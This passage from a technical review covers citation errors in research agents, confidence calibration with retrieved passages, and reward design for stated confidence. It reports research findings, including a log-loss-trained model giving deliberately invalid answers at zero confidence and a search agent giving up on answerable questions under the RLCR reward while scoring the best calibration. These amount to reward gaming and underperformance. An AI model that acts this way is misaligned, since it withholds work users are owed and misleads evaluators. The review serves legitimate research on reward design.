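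These rates treat each component's input as correct, so a component passes even if it repeats an invented claim. In one AI-Q run, a searcher invented US Space Force plans to share tracking data. The researcher repeated them with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put both the plans and the links in the report.

To find where errors in the final report began, the researchers took the sentences that failed citation recall against the original pages. They tested the orchestrator first for each sentence, and if it had made no error, they traced the supporting spans back to the component that wrote them and repeated the test. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors (200 of about 236) began with the orchestrator, compared with 52.6 percent in MS-Agent and 100 percent in TrajectoryKit.

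AI-Q's orchestrator has a lower error rate than its researchers, but it writes every sentence that readers see. The tracing also works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing attributes the failure only to the orchestrator. The 84.7 percent is therefore good evidence that the final writing step needs fixing, but weaker evidence that the earlier steps are sound.

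About 70 percent of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99 percent involved citations, partly because reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. Most of the errors by TrajectoryKit's orchestrator were invented content, such as precise statistics that the cited source didn't contain.

Graduate students checked the classification on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two people labeled each sentence independently (kappa 0.71), and a third settled disagreements. The automatic label matched the final human label for 76 percent of the sentences (kappa 0.62), and the supporting spans matched for 75 percent of the relevant sentences. With this much disagreement, large differences in the table are more trustworthy than small ones. The check covered only AI-Q, so it provides little evidence of how well the method handles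 the other two systems.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes separately on 50 questions. One replaces the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages those notes cite. The other adds an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
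|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

The paper describes the gain in recall as 5 percent, but it is about 5 percentage points. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so neither gain is conclusive alone. (Every version answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat stronger than those errors suggest.)

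In a follow-up trace after the instruction was added, uncited output fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 percent, so the share of other citation errors must have grown from about 22 to 47 percent. The instruction seems to have helped the orchestrator attach a source more than it helped it attach every source it needed. Demanding more citations may not help with that. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited claims, 1,272, but had the lowest share of supported ones among the frontier models.

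### Choosing a method

| Task | Suitable method | Extra cost | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers from a few passages | Cite while writing, then repair the numbers | 0.015 to 0.4 seconds per claim | Invented claims can keep a citation |
| Answers from a fixed document set | Citation interface or exact quotations | Slightly more input for the interface; retries and refusals for strict quotation | A real quotation may not support the claim |
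| Answers where an unsupported claim could do harm | Check statements before merging them | Up to twelve model calls for five passages | Lost content and mistakes by the checker |
| Long research reports | Give the writer original extracts with their sources, then audit the report | Changes to the system and a judge call per claim | Inventions and incomplete citations |

For short answers, I would start by having the model cite sources as it writes, then count how many bad citations have a better source among the retrieved passages. If most do, as in Amazon's case, I would try word matching first because it takes little compute. Otherwise, changing the citation numbers won't help, and the developer needs a check that can remove claims.

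A citation interface suits a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals or a set of contracts, because the developer controls the documents and can store them with stable locations. If a wrong answer matters, the developer still needs to check that the cited passages support the answer. Developers who can't use such an interface can ask the model for exact quotations and use string matching to check them against the documents.

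Keeping each source attached to its original text until the final writing step helps most with long reports, and also helps with reports that need regular updates. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, Chen and Bao (2026) store every source's address, title, text and date. Their software fetches the pages again, and uses a model to identify changes only if the new text is less than 90 percent similar to the old. Updating a report this way used up to 33 percent fewer tokens than writing a new one, at similar quality, but they didn't measure whether the citations supported the claims.

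None of these methods shows that the model relied on the source it cites. A developer who needs to know this can run ContextCite on a sample of answers, if the model's interface allows it.

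## Measuring stated confidence when the answer rests on retrieved passages

Few readers open every citation, so most will rely on how sure the answer sounds. To test whether that confidence is reliable, researchers collect a confidence score for each answer, check whether the answer is correct, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. The result depends partly on how they obtain the confidence scores.

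### Asking, reading probabilities and sampling

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for it in the prompt, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase from a fixed scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases, each tied to a probability range. For example, "likely" means 0.6 to 0.7 and "highly likely" means 0.8 to 0.9. Asking works with any commercial model and adds only a few tokens.

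Researchers can also read the probabilities the model gave its own words. If "1931" had a probability of 0.9, that is a measure of confidence, but a model can word the same answer in several ways, which divides the probability among them. A method called P(True) gets around this by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true, and comparing the two possible replies:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”}) + p(\text{“False”})}.$$

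Agreement between samples can be used to estimate confidence from the model's text output alone. The software sends the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often the most common answer appears. If 12 of 16 samples give 1931 and four give 1932, the confidence is 0.75. This method requires generating 16 answers instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets a confidence of 1.

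P(True) and stated confidence don't always change together. In the dialogues that *Not One Belief* (2026) examines, P(True) changed mainly when a rival answer contradicted the model's. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and depended on the number of turns in the conversation rather than the evidence.

*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each question came with three passages, and some sets included passages written to mislead. The table gives ECE averaged over four datasets.

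| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.479 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.434 | 0.414 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.464 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.391 | 0.170 |

For the two DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, agreement did far better than asking the model for its confidence, but for Qwen2.5-7B it did worse. P(True) did worse than asking for three of the four models, even though it requires access to the model's probabilities.

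### What passages add to the judgment

A model that gives a bridge's opening year from memory only has to judge how reliable its recall is. With retrieved passages, it also has to judge whether any of them is about the right bridge, how far to trust the source, and how to weigh passages that disagree.

Suppose the retriever finds the answer for 60 percent of questions. The model is right 90 percent of the time when the answer is there and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. Its overall accuracy is

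$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

A model that treats its passages as if they always answered the question would state 90 percent confidence every time and be overconfident by 28 points. To reduce that gap, the model must recognize when the passages don't answer the question.

Retrieval also changes how reliable a model's stated confidence is. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) gave three larger open models evidence in three steps and recorded their answers and confidence at each step. Before seeing any evidence, Mistral Small 4 stated at least 70 percent confidence for nearly every HotpotQA question but got only 39.1 percent right. After three steps, it got 83.0 percent right.

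Chhikara then fitted a correction to the answers the models gave without evidence. It replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that level that were right, adjusted so that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. The correction improved calibration after one and two steps of evidence, but after three steps it made calibration worse for all three models. It probably lowered high confidence too much, because most confident answers were wrong without evidence and many more of them were right by the third step. A developer who corrects stated confidence should therefore fit the correction to answers that the system wrote with its retrieved passages.

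### Ordinary passages and misleading ones

For their main measurement, Liu and colleagues used ordinary retrieval. Each model received three Wikipedia passages in random order, reasoned about the question, and gave an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers used 800 questions from each of three datasets and 150 from Bamboogle. These are the ECE scores with BM25, a retriever that matches words:

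| Model | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.496 | 0.369 | 0.566 | 0.409 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.190 | 0.439 | 0.473 | 0.650 | 0.438 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.219 | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.630 | 0.448 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.266 | 0.587 | 0.602 | 0.753 | 0.552 |

Every average is above 0.4. With a second retriever, which matches passages by meaning, the averages were between 0.42 and 0.58, and no prompt change brought any of them below 0.4. Results look much better on StrategyQA than on the other datasets, probably because its questions have yes-or-no answers. Guessing gets half of them right, which limits how overconfident a model can be.

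To find the cause, Liu and colleagues took a passage that contained the right answer and added two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages, which were irrelevant to the question, related but unhelpful, or supportive of a wrong answer. The table gives average ECE for two of the models, with ranges covering different positions of the passage that contained the right answer.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
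|---|---|---|
| Good passage alone | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| With two related ones | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| With two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| With two contradictory ones | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

Contradictory passages raised expected calibration error (ECE) by far the most. The models' average confidence stayed close to what it had been with the good passage alone, so ECE rose mainly because more of the answers were wrong. For example, if a model states 95 percent confidence and is right 90 times in 100, the gap is 0.05. If contradictory passages cut its accuracy to 50 in 100 and its stated confidence doesn't change, the gap grows to 0.45.

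One question was about the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*, and each of the three passages gave a different planet. Llama-3.1-8B noted the conflict, chose a wrong planet, and stated 80 percent confidence. The wrong choice is understandable because false passages outnumbered true ones two to one throughout this test, but the high confidence is harder to defend because at most one of the three passages could be right.

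Irrelevant and merely related passages raised average confidence, even though they added no evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text itself, which seems to give the model false certainty. Calibration worsened only slightly. For the DeepSeek model, irrelevant passages raised average ECE by at most 0.016, less than the margin of error, which is about 0.035 on the larger datasets and 0.08 on Bamboogle. Irrelevant passages did more harm to the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. With the good passage alone, Llama-3.1-8B gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68 percent of the time. With irrelevant passages added, that fell to between 53 and 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

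*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, also found that poor passages do limited harm when a good one is present. It tested Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, both with about seven billion parameters. The poor passages ranked highly in a search but did not contain the answer. The table gives Brier scores for agreement among 16 samples, excluding refusals.

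| Passages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten bad | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One good, nine bad | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| One good, 19 bad | 0.028 | 0.075 |

A single good passage greatly improved the scores, and adding ten more bad ones made almost no difference. Part of the improvement comes from accuracy, because the Brier score reflects both how often a model is right and how well its confidence tracks whether it is right. Stated confidence was more erratic. In English, the score for asking once was 0.208 with nine bad passages beside the good one and 0.042 with 19. This difference is hard to explain and suggests that asking only once for a number gives an unstable measurement.

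Zhou and colleagues also counted refusals. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions it could answer. It declined 35.5 percent of them when given ten bad passages, and none when one of the ten was good. With only bad passages, the models were also strongly overconfident in the answers they did give. A system can therefore abstain too often and still be overconfident when it answers.

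### Searching, coding and confidence in wrong answers

In these tests, the researchers chose the passages, but in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let the model search for itself in a pilot experiment. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered from memory, then with a prompt that let it search, and finally after RLVR with the Search-R1 recipe. For mathematics problems, the experiment used a tool for running Python code instead of search, and a different training recipe.

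They measured average confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong. Without a shared set of questions, a version that solved more of the easy ones would be left with a harder set of errors.

| Dataset and tool | Accuracy, no tool | Prompted | Trained | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
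| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

With search, the model answered correctly more often but stated higher confidence in its remaining wrong answers. With code, its confidence in wrong answers fell, but was still very high at 0.87. Both sets of experiments trained the model for correct answers, so the correctness reward alone can't explain the difference.

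Xuan and colleagues explain it by the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even when nothing it returns answers the question. The model may then treat the search itself as verification, or treat a passage as evidence because it shares words with the question.

This explanation fits the finding in NOVA that irrelevant passages raised confidence, but the pilot doesn't test it. Mathematics problems differ from factual questions in more than the available tool, and the models had different training recipes. A more direct test would keep the factual questions and have the search engine report when it found nothing relevant. If the explanation is right, the model's confidence in its wrong answers should fall.

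The pilot also doesn't establish that search worsens calibration, although Xuan and colleagues describe the result that way. Calibration depends on the share of wrong answers as well as the model's confidence in them. After training, the model's ECE on Natural Questions was 0.528. The paper gives no ECE for answers from memory, but if the model was about as confident in all its answers as in the wrong ones, its ECE was at least 0.879 − 0.155 = 0.72. On this estimate, search and training together improved calibration considerably. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 0.67 from memory and 0.70 after training, because the gain in accuracy was smaller than the rise in confidence.

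The quality of the search engine can change ECE just as much. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the trained model got 34.8 percent right with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its ECE was 0.610. With a commercial web search, it got 76.2 percent right, so its ECE would have been 0.24 even if it had stated 100 percent confidence in every answer. Better retrieval can therefore improve calibration without making the model better at recognizing its mistakes.

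### Evidence that search helps

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the most favorable result for search. The study took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked models to guess the hidden labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7 percent correctly without search and 89.3 percent with it.

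However, this task measures whether a model can identify the experts' confidence, not whether its confidence in its own answers is well calibrated. The reports print each label in brackets after the statement, so a search that found the original sentence could have returned the hidden label with it. The result is still useful for answers that need to pass on a source's own uncertainty.

Lacombe and colleagues found that moderate amounts of extra reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimate the experts' confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that slow, step-by-step reasoning improved calibration, even in models not trained to reason that way. The second study is the better guide here because it measured models' confidence in their own answers rather than their estimates of experts' confidence, though it doesn't settle how reasoning affects stated confidence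 when passages conflict.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, give a more direct comparison, with ten models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. The models forecast the outcomes of 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model made a forecast at five points in the life of each market, with and without web search, and the searches returned only pages from before the forecast date. The researchers compared its Brier score with that of the market price:

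$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}.$$

Search improved the overall score of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59, but the benefit depended on the subject. It helped every model on economics and sports. It helped five models and hurt five on finance, and it hurt six on science and technology and seven on politics. On politics, search lowered GPT-5.2's skill from −0.005, which almost matched the market, to −0.484, which means its Brier score was 48 percent worse than the market's.

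These scores combine calibration with accuracy, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each subject had only 30 markets, so the small average losses on politics and science could be due to chance. The large gains on economics are more convincing, but those gains may be specific to forecasting, where a recent news story can nearly settle the question. Repeated searching won't settle an old date on which two archives disagree.

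### Harder searches and larger models

In BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, agents state their confidence in each answer. According to Xuan and colleagues, its creators found higher calibration errors in agents with tools than in models without them. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on the same benchmark. When the models stated 90 to 94 percent confidence, they were right at most 53 percent of the time. The prompt may have contributed, because it told them to assume every question had an answer and never to report that they couldn't find one.

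The agents' stated confidence was still informative. Almost no answers were right when confidence was below 70 percent, and accuracy was more than double the average when it was above 95 percent. Ou and colleagues therefore had the agent start again whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For gpt-oss-120b, this raised accuracy from 33.8 to 52.1 percent with an average of 3.8 attempts per question, compared with 47.5 percent for a majority vote over ten attempts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that other agents' stated confidence can rank answers but needs correcting before it can be read as a probability.

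BrowseComp-Plus makes newer agents easier to compare. It pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so changes in the web aren't mistaken for changes in the model. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) reports both accuracy and calibration error for agents tested on this benchmark.

Calibration varies among current commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested frontier models on private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated and was underconfident on every type of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated. Larger models were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The test did not include retrieved passages, so its results show only that overconfidence is not universal.

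In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six frontier models a folder of invented financial documents to search. When the folder held only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 82.9 percent of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85.2 percent correctly. When it also held irrelevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 78.9 percent and Gemini's to 67.5 percent. Sánchez concludes that stated confidence was not a reliable sign of which answers were wrong. In a separate chart-reading test, Gemini's stated confidence averaged 97.8 percent and its accuracy was 84.3 percent, while Claude Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 89.3 percent and its accuracy was 97.1 percent.

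The document test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, so the standard error on an accuracy of 83 percent is about 6 points. That is too large to distinguish models with similar accuracy. Sánchez also found that some conclusions depended on how the grading program matched answers. The study is better evidence that frontier models still make confident mistakes when they search than it is of how often they make them.

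Small open models remain useful because researchers can retrain them, read their token probabilities, and change one thing at a time. This let NOVA separate contradictory passages from irrelevant ones, and let Xuan and colleagues compare a model before and after training. The effects are unlikely to be the same size in larger models. A larger model may detect conflicts between passages more reliably and lower its confidence accordingly, or it may answer more questions correctly, leaving less room for overconfidence.

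NOVA left out commercial models because its later stages required fine-tuning, but its test with added passages needs only an answer and a stated confidence, so a developer can run it on a deployed system. Calibration should be calculated separately for questions where the passages agree, conflict or lack the answer. Many easy questions could otherwise produce a low overall ECE that hides serious overconfidence when passages conflict.

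## Training a model to state its confidence

The Brier score favors honest confidence, but it fails as the only reward because an empty answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT, reports this outcome in a seven-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell to zero when they trained it on the Brier score alone.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

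Their remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), also pays for the answer. With $o$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence,

$$R = o - (q - o)^2.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Stating confidence $q = p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 with probability 0.9 and in 1932 with probability 0.1. Answering 1931 with 90 percent confidence has an expected reward of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for answering 1932 with 10 percent confidence. Claiming certainty about 1931 lowers the expected reward only slightly, to 0.80, but claiming certainty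 about an answer with an even chance of being right would lower it from 0.25 to 0.

Not every score that favors honest confidence works here. Log loss is a common alternative, and combining it with the correctness reward gives

$$R_{\log} = o + o \ln q + (1-o)\ln(1-q).$$

The expected reward for a model that honestly states its confidence $p$ is then $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is 0 at $p = 0$ but −0.19 at $p = 0.5$, and it stays negative until $p$ reaches about 0.65. A model with 60 percent confidence in its answer would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. A larger bonus for right answers shrinks this range but can't eliminate it, because the slope of the expected reward is always negative close to $p = 0$.

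Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with log loss did so almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34.4 percent right. The flaw in log loss did much less harm on HotpotQA, where the log-loss version reached 59.5 percent accuracy, compared with 62.1 percent for the Brier version.

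### Training with missing evidence

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues changed HotpotQA so that the model would often lack evidence. Each training question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one, and a third had neither. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence.

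One of the questions asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and none of its paragraphs gives it. The model trained for correctness answered "American". The RLCR model noted that the paragraphs only listed his French and Italian films, answered "French", and stated 40 percent confidence. (The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French".)

The table gives accuracy and ECE.

| Test questions | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
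|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, both paragraphs present | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing as in training | 30.4%, 0.59 | 46.0%, 0.54 | 44.4%, 0.08 |
| Six other datasets, average | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |

In every row, the model trained with the correctness reward has an ECE equal to its error rate, which is what a model gets if it claims near certainty every time. Its calibration seems to improve on HotpotQA because it gets more answers right, which lowers its ECE. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed, so the harm to calibration is visible as a rise in ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

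That harm is less certain than the benefit of RLCR. When the researchers told the correctness-trained model to analyze its doubts first, as the RLCR model does, its ECE on the other datasets was 0.39, about the same as before training. With two other starting models, OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B, the correctness reward changed this ECE by at most 0.01. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and somewhat different tests. ECE on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.49 to 0.60 with the correctness reward and fell to 0.20 with RLCR. But the correctness-trained model's accuracy on those datasets also fell, from 45.4 to 39.5 percent, which accounts for about half of the increase in ECE. Correctness training left the models overconfident in all these experiments and made them more overconfident in some.

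The average for RLCR also obscures large calibration errors in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, the model got 91 percent right but had an ECE of 0.30, so its stated confidence was much too low. On SimpleQA, it got 12 percent right with an ECE of 0.34, so its stated confidence was much too high. None of the six datasets came with retrieved passages. The HotpotQA results are more relevant to a retrieval-augmented system, but the model was trained on the same kind of question.

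A developer who can't retrain the answering model can instead train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a second model of the same size. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. On the other datasets, it was worse than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This approach also requires running two large models.

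### When an agent gives up

Xuan and colleagues used the RLCR reward to train search agents with the Search-R1 recipe. The smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 43.1 percent of Natural Questions correctly after training with a correctness reward, but 22.3 percent after training with RLCR.

The cause lies in how the reward treats low confidence. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so being right is worth

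$$\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] + q^2 = 2q.$$

When the agent states full confidence, a right answer earns 2 more points of reward than a wrong one. At zero confidence both earn 0, so searching well doesn't increase the agent's reward.

An overconfident agent can easily end up stating zero confidence. Suppose it gets a type of question right 20 percent of the time but states 90 percent confidence. Its expected reward is 0.04 − 0.49 = −0.45. Lowering its stated confidence to 20 percent would raise the reward to 0.04, and lowering it to zero would raise the reward to 0, which is nearly as good. Even an agent that states its confidence honestly gains little by improving on hard questions, because its expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is its chance of success, and the slope of $p^2$ is $2p$. Raising $p$ from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a correctness reward.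 Raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17.

The published results suggest that the small agent did give up on many questions. Its ECE and Brier score were identical on each of the three question sets, for example 0.091 on Natural Questions. That happens when a model states only 0 or 100 percent confidence, since both measures then equal the share of questions where the stated confidence was wrong. From these scores and the agent's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, we estimate that it stated 100 percent confidence on about 31 percent of Natural Questions and got about 71 percent of those right. By the same estimate, it stated 0 percent on the rest and got nearly all of them wrong. The correctness-trained agent answered 43.1 percent of all the questions correctly, so many of the questions the small agent gave up on must have been answerable.

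The agent that had stopped attempting the task had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.091, the lowest of any agent on that dataset, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen it.

### Keeping right answers worth more

Xuan and colleagues tested two changes. The first puts a weight $\lambda$ on the Brier score:

$$R_\lambda = o - \lambda(q-o)^2.$$

The expected reward is still highest at $q = p$, where it equals $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda p^2$. At $\lambda = 1/3$, a right answer with zero confidence earns 2/3 and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the agent always has an incentive to answer correctly.

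Their second change is the margin-separated reward, which pays $1 + \beta_1[1-(1-q)^2]$ for a right answer and $-\beta_2 q^2$ for a wrong one. With equal weights $\beta$, its expected value is

$$p + \beta\bigl[p^2 - (q-p)^2\bigr],$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p + \beta p^2$. With unequal weights, the best confidence becomes

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}.$$

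If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, an agent with a 50 percent chance of being right maximizes its reward by stating 33 percent confidence. The reward is therefore calibrated only when the weights are equal, and the paper doesn't report its weights.

Here are accuracy and ECE for all three agents.

| Agent and test | Correctness reward | RLCR ($\lambda = 1$) | $\lambda = 1/3$ | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
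| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1%, 0.528 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 44.5%, 0.307 | 45.5%, 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA Verified | 34.8%, 0.610 | 21.2%, 0.027 | 35.8%, 0.203 | 36.6%, 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1%, 0.363 | 65.2%, 0.221 | 67.7%, 0.281 | 69.3%, 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA Verified | 40.7%, 0.441 | 24.4%, 0.050 | 40.5%, 0.177 | 40.9%, 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7%, 0.452 | 28.5%, 0.115 | 44.2%, 0.274 | 45.5%, 0.272 |
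| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA Verified | 42.2%, 0.287 | 33.1%, 0.036 | 40.1%, 0.127 | 41.8%, 0.106 |

Both changes restored accuracy. The 7B agent's results also fit the explanation. With RLCR, it did well on Natural Questions, most of which it could answer, but lost 16 points on SimpleQA Verified, where it was less likely to succeed. The same reasoning may explain why RLCR reduced accuracy so little in the HotpotQA experiment, where the model was given its paragraphs and didn't have to search for them.

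The weighted Brier reward strictly separates right and wrong answers whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, so this separation can't explain why the margin-separated reward did slightly better, although Xuan and colleagues credit it. Dividing the weighted Brier reward by $1-\lambda$ gives the margin-separated reward with equal weights of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1/3$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/2$. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel the difference in scale, except in the penalty for a broken format. The gap between the last two columns must therefore come from the choice of weights, the format penalty or chance. I would start with the weighted Brier reward because it has one setting and is calibrated at any value of it.

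Small changes to a confidence reward can greatly change what it encourages. *SEVA* (2026), which trains an agent to check whether sources support claims, adds $0.15q$ for a right verdict and subtracts $0.10q$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the agent's stated confidence. If the agent has probability $p$ of being right, the expected value is $q(0.25p - 0.10)$. The agent therefore maximizes this term by stating 100 percent confidence when $p$ is above 40 percent and 0 when it is below, so the term rewards exaggeration even though it looks like a reward for calibration.

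### Why error remains

An ECE of about 0.3 on Natural Questions is a large improvement on 0.528, but still far too high for a reader to take the stated confidences literally. In the 3B and 4B agents, ECE and the Brier score stayed almost equal under both gentler rewards, which suggests that these agents still mostly stated confidences near 0% or 100%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation. Before training, the three models they examined stated less than 50 percent confidence in under 5 percent of their responses, and they were as sure of wrong answers as of right ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. If the model states confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the update to that value's score (its logit) is proportional to

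$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values.

Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, and the model states 95 percent confidence 99 times in 100 and 30 percent the other time. Stating 30 percent, the honest value, earns a much higher reward, but the update toward it is only 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the update would be 0.106, about 25 times as large.

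Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and give each a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all responses is 0.6. The training set has equal numbers of responses at each target value, so training covers the full range of confidence. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these responses, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from the right ones.

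Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight general datasets, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.47 before training, 0.31 after RLCR alone, and 0.18 after CalibSFT followed by RLCR. Accuracy was also about 2 points higher with both steps than with RLCR alone. An ECE of 0.18 is low enough for ranking answers or sending doubtful ones to a person, but the tests don't show whether it stays that low when retrieved passages contradict each other.

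A model can also lower its ECE by learning how often it succeeds overall. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter agent succeeded at 5.7 percent of steps. Training with four versions of a calibration reward lowered its average confidence from 47.5 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, and this drop accounted for much of the improvement in ECE. The agent also became somewhat better at telling which attempts would succeed. Its AUROC early in a task rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 under a reward for format alone. Developers should report AUROC alongside ECE to show how well the model tells successes from failures.

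The Brier score may not be the best training signal. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards computed across several questions, based on how many the model can answer at a tolerated level of risk. With these rewards, removing the Brier score made little difference or helped.

### Learning from passages that disagree

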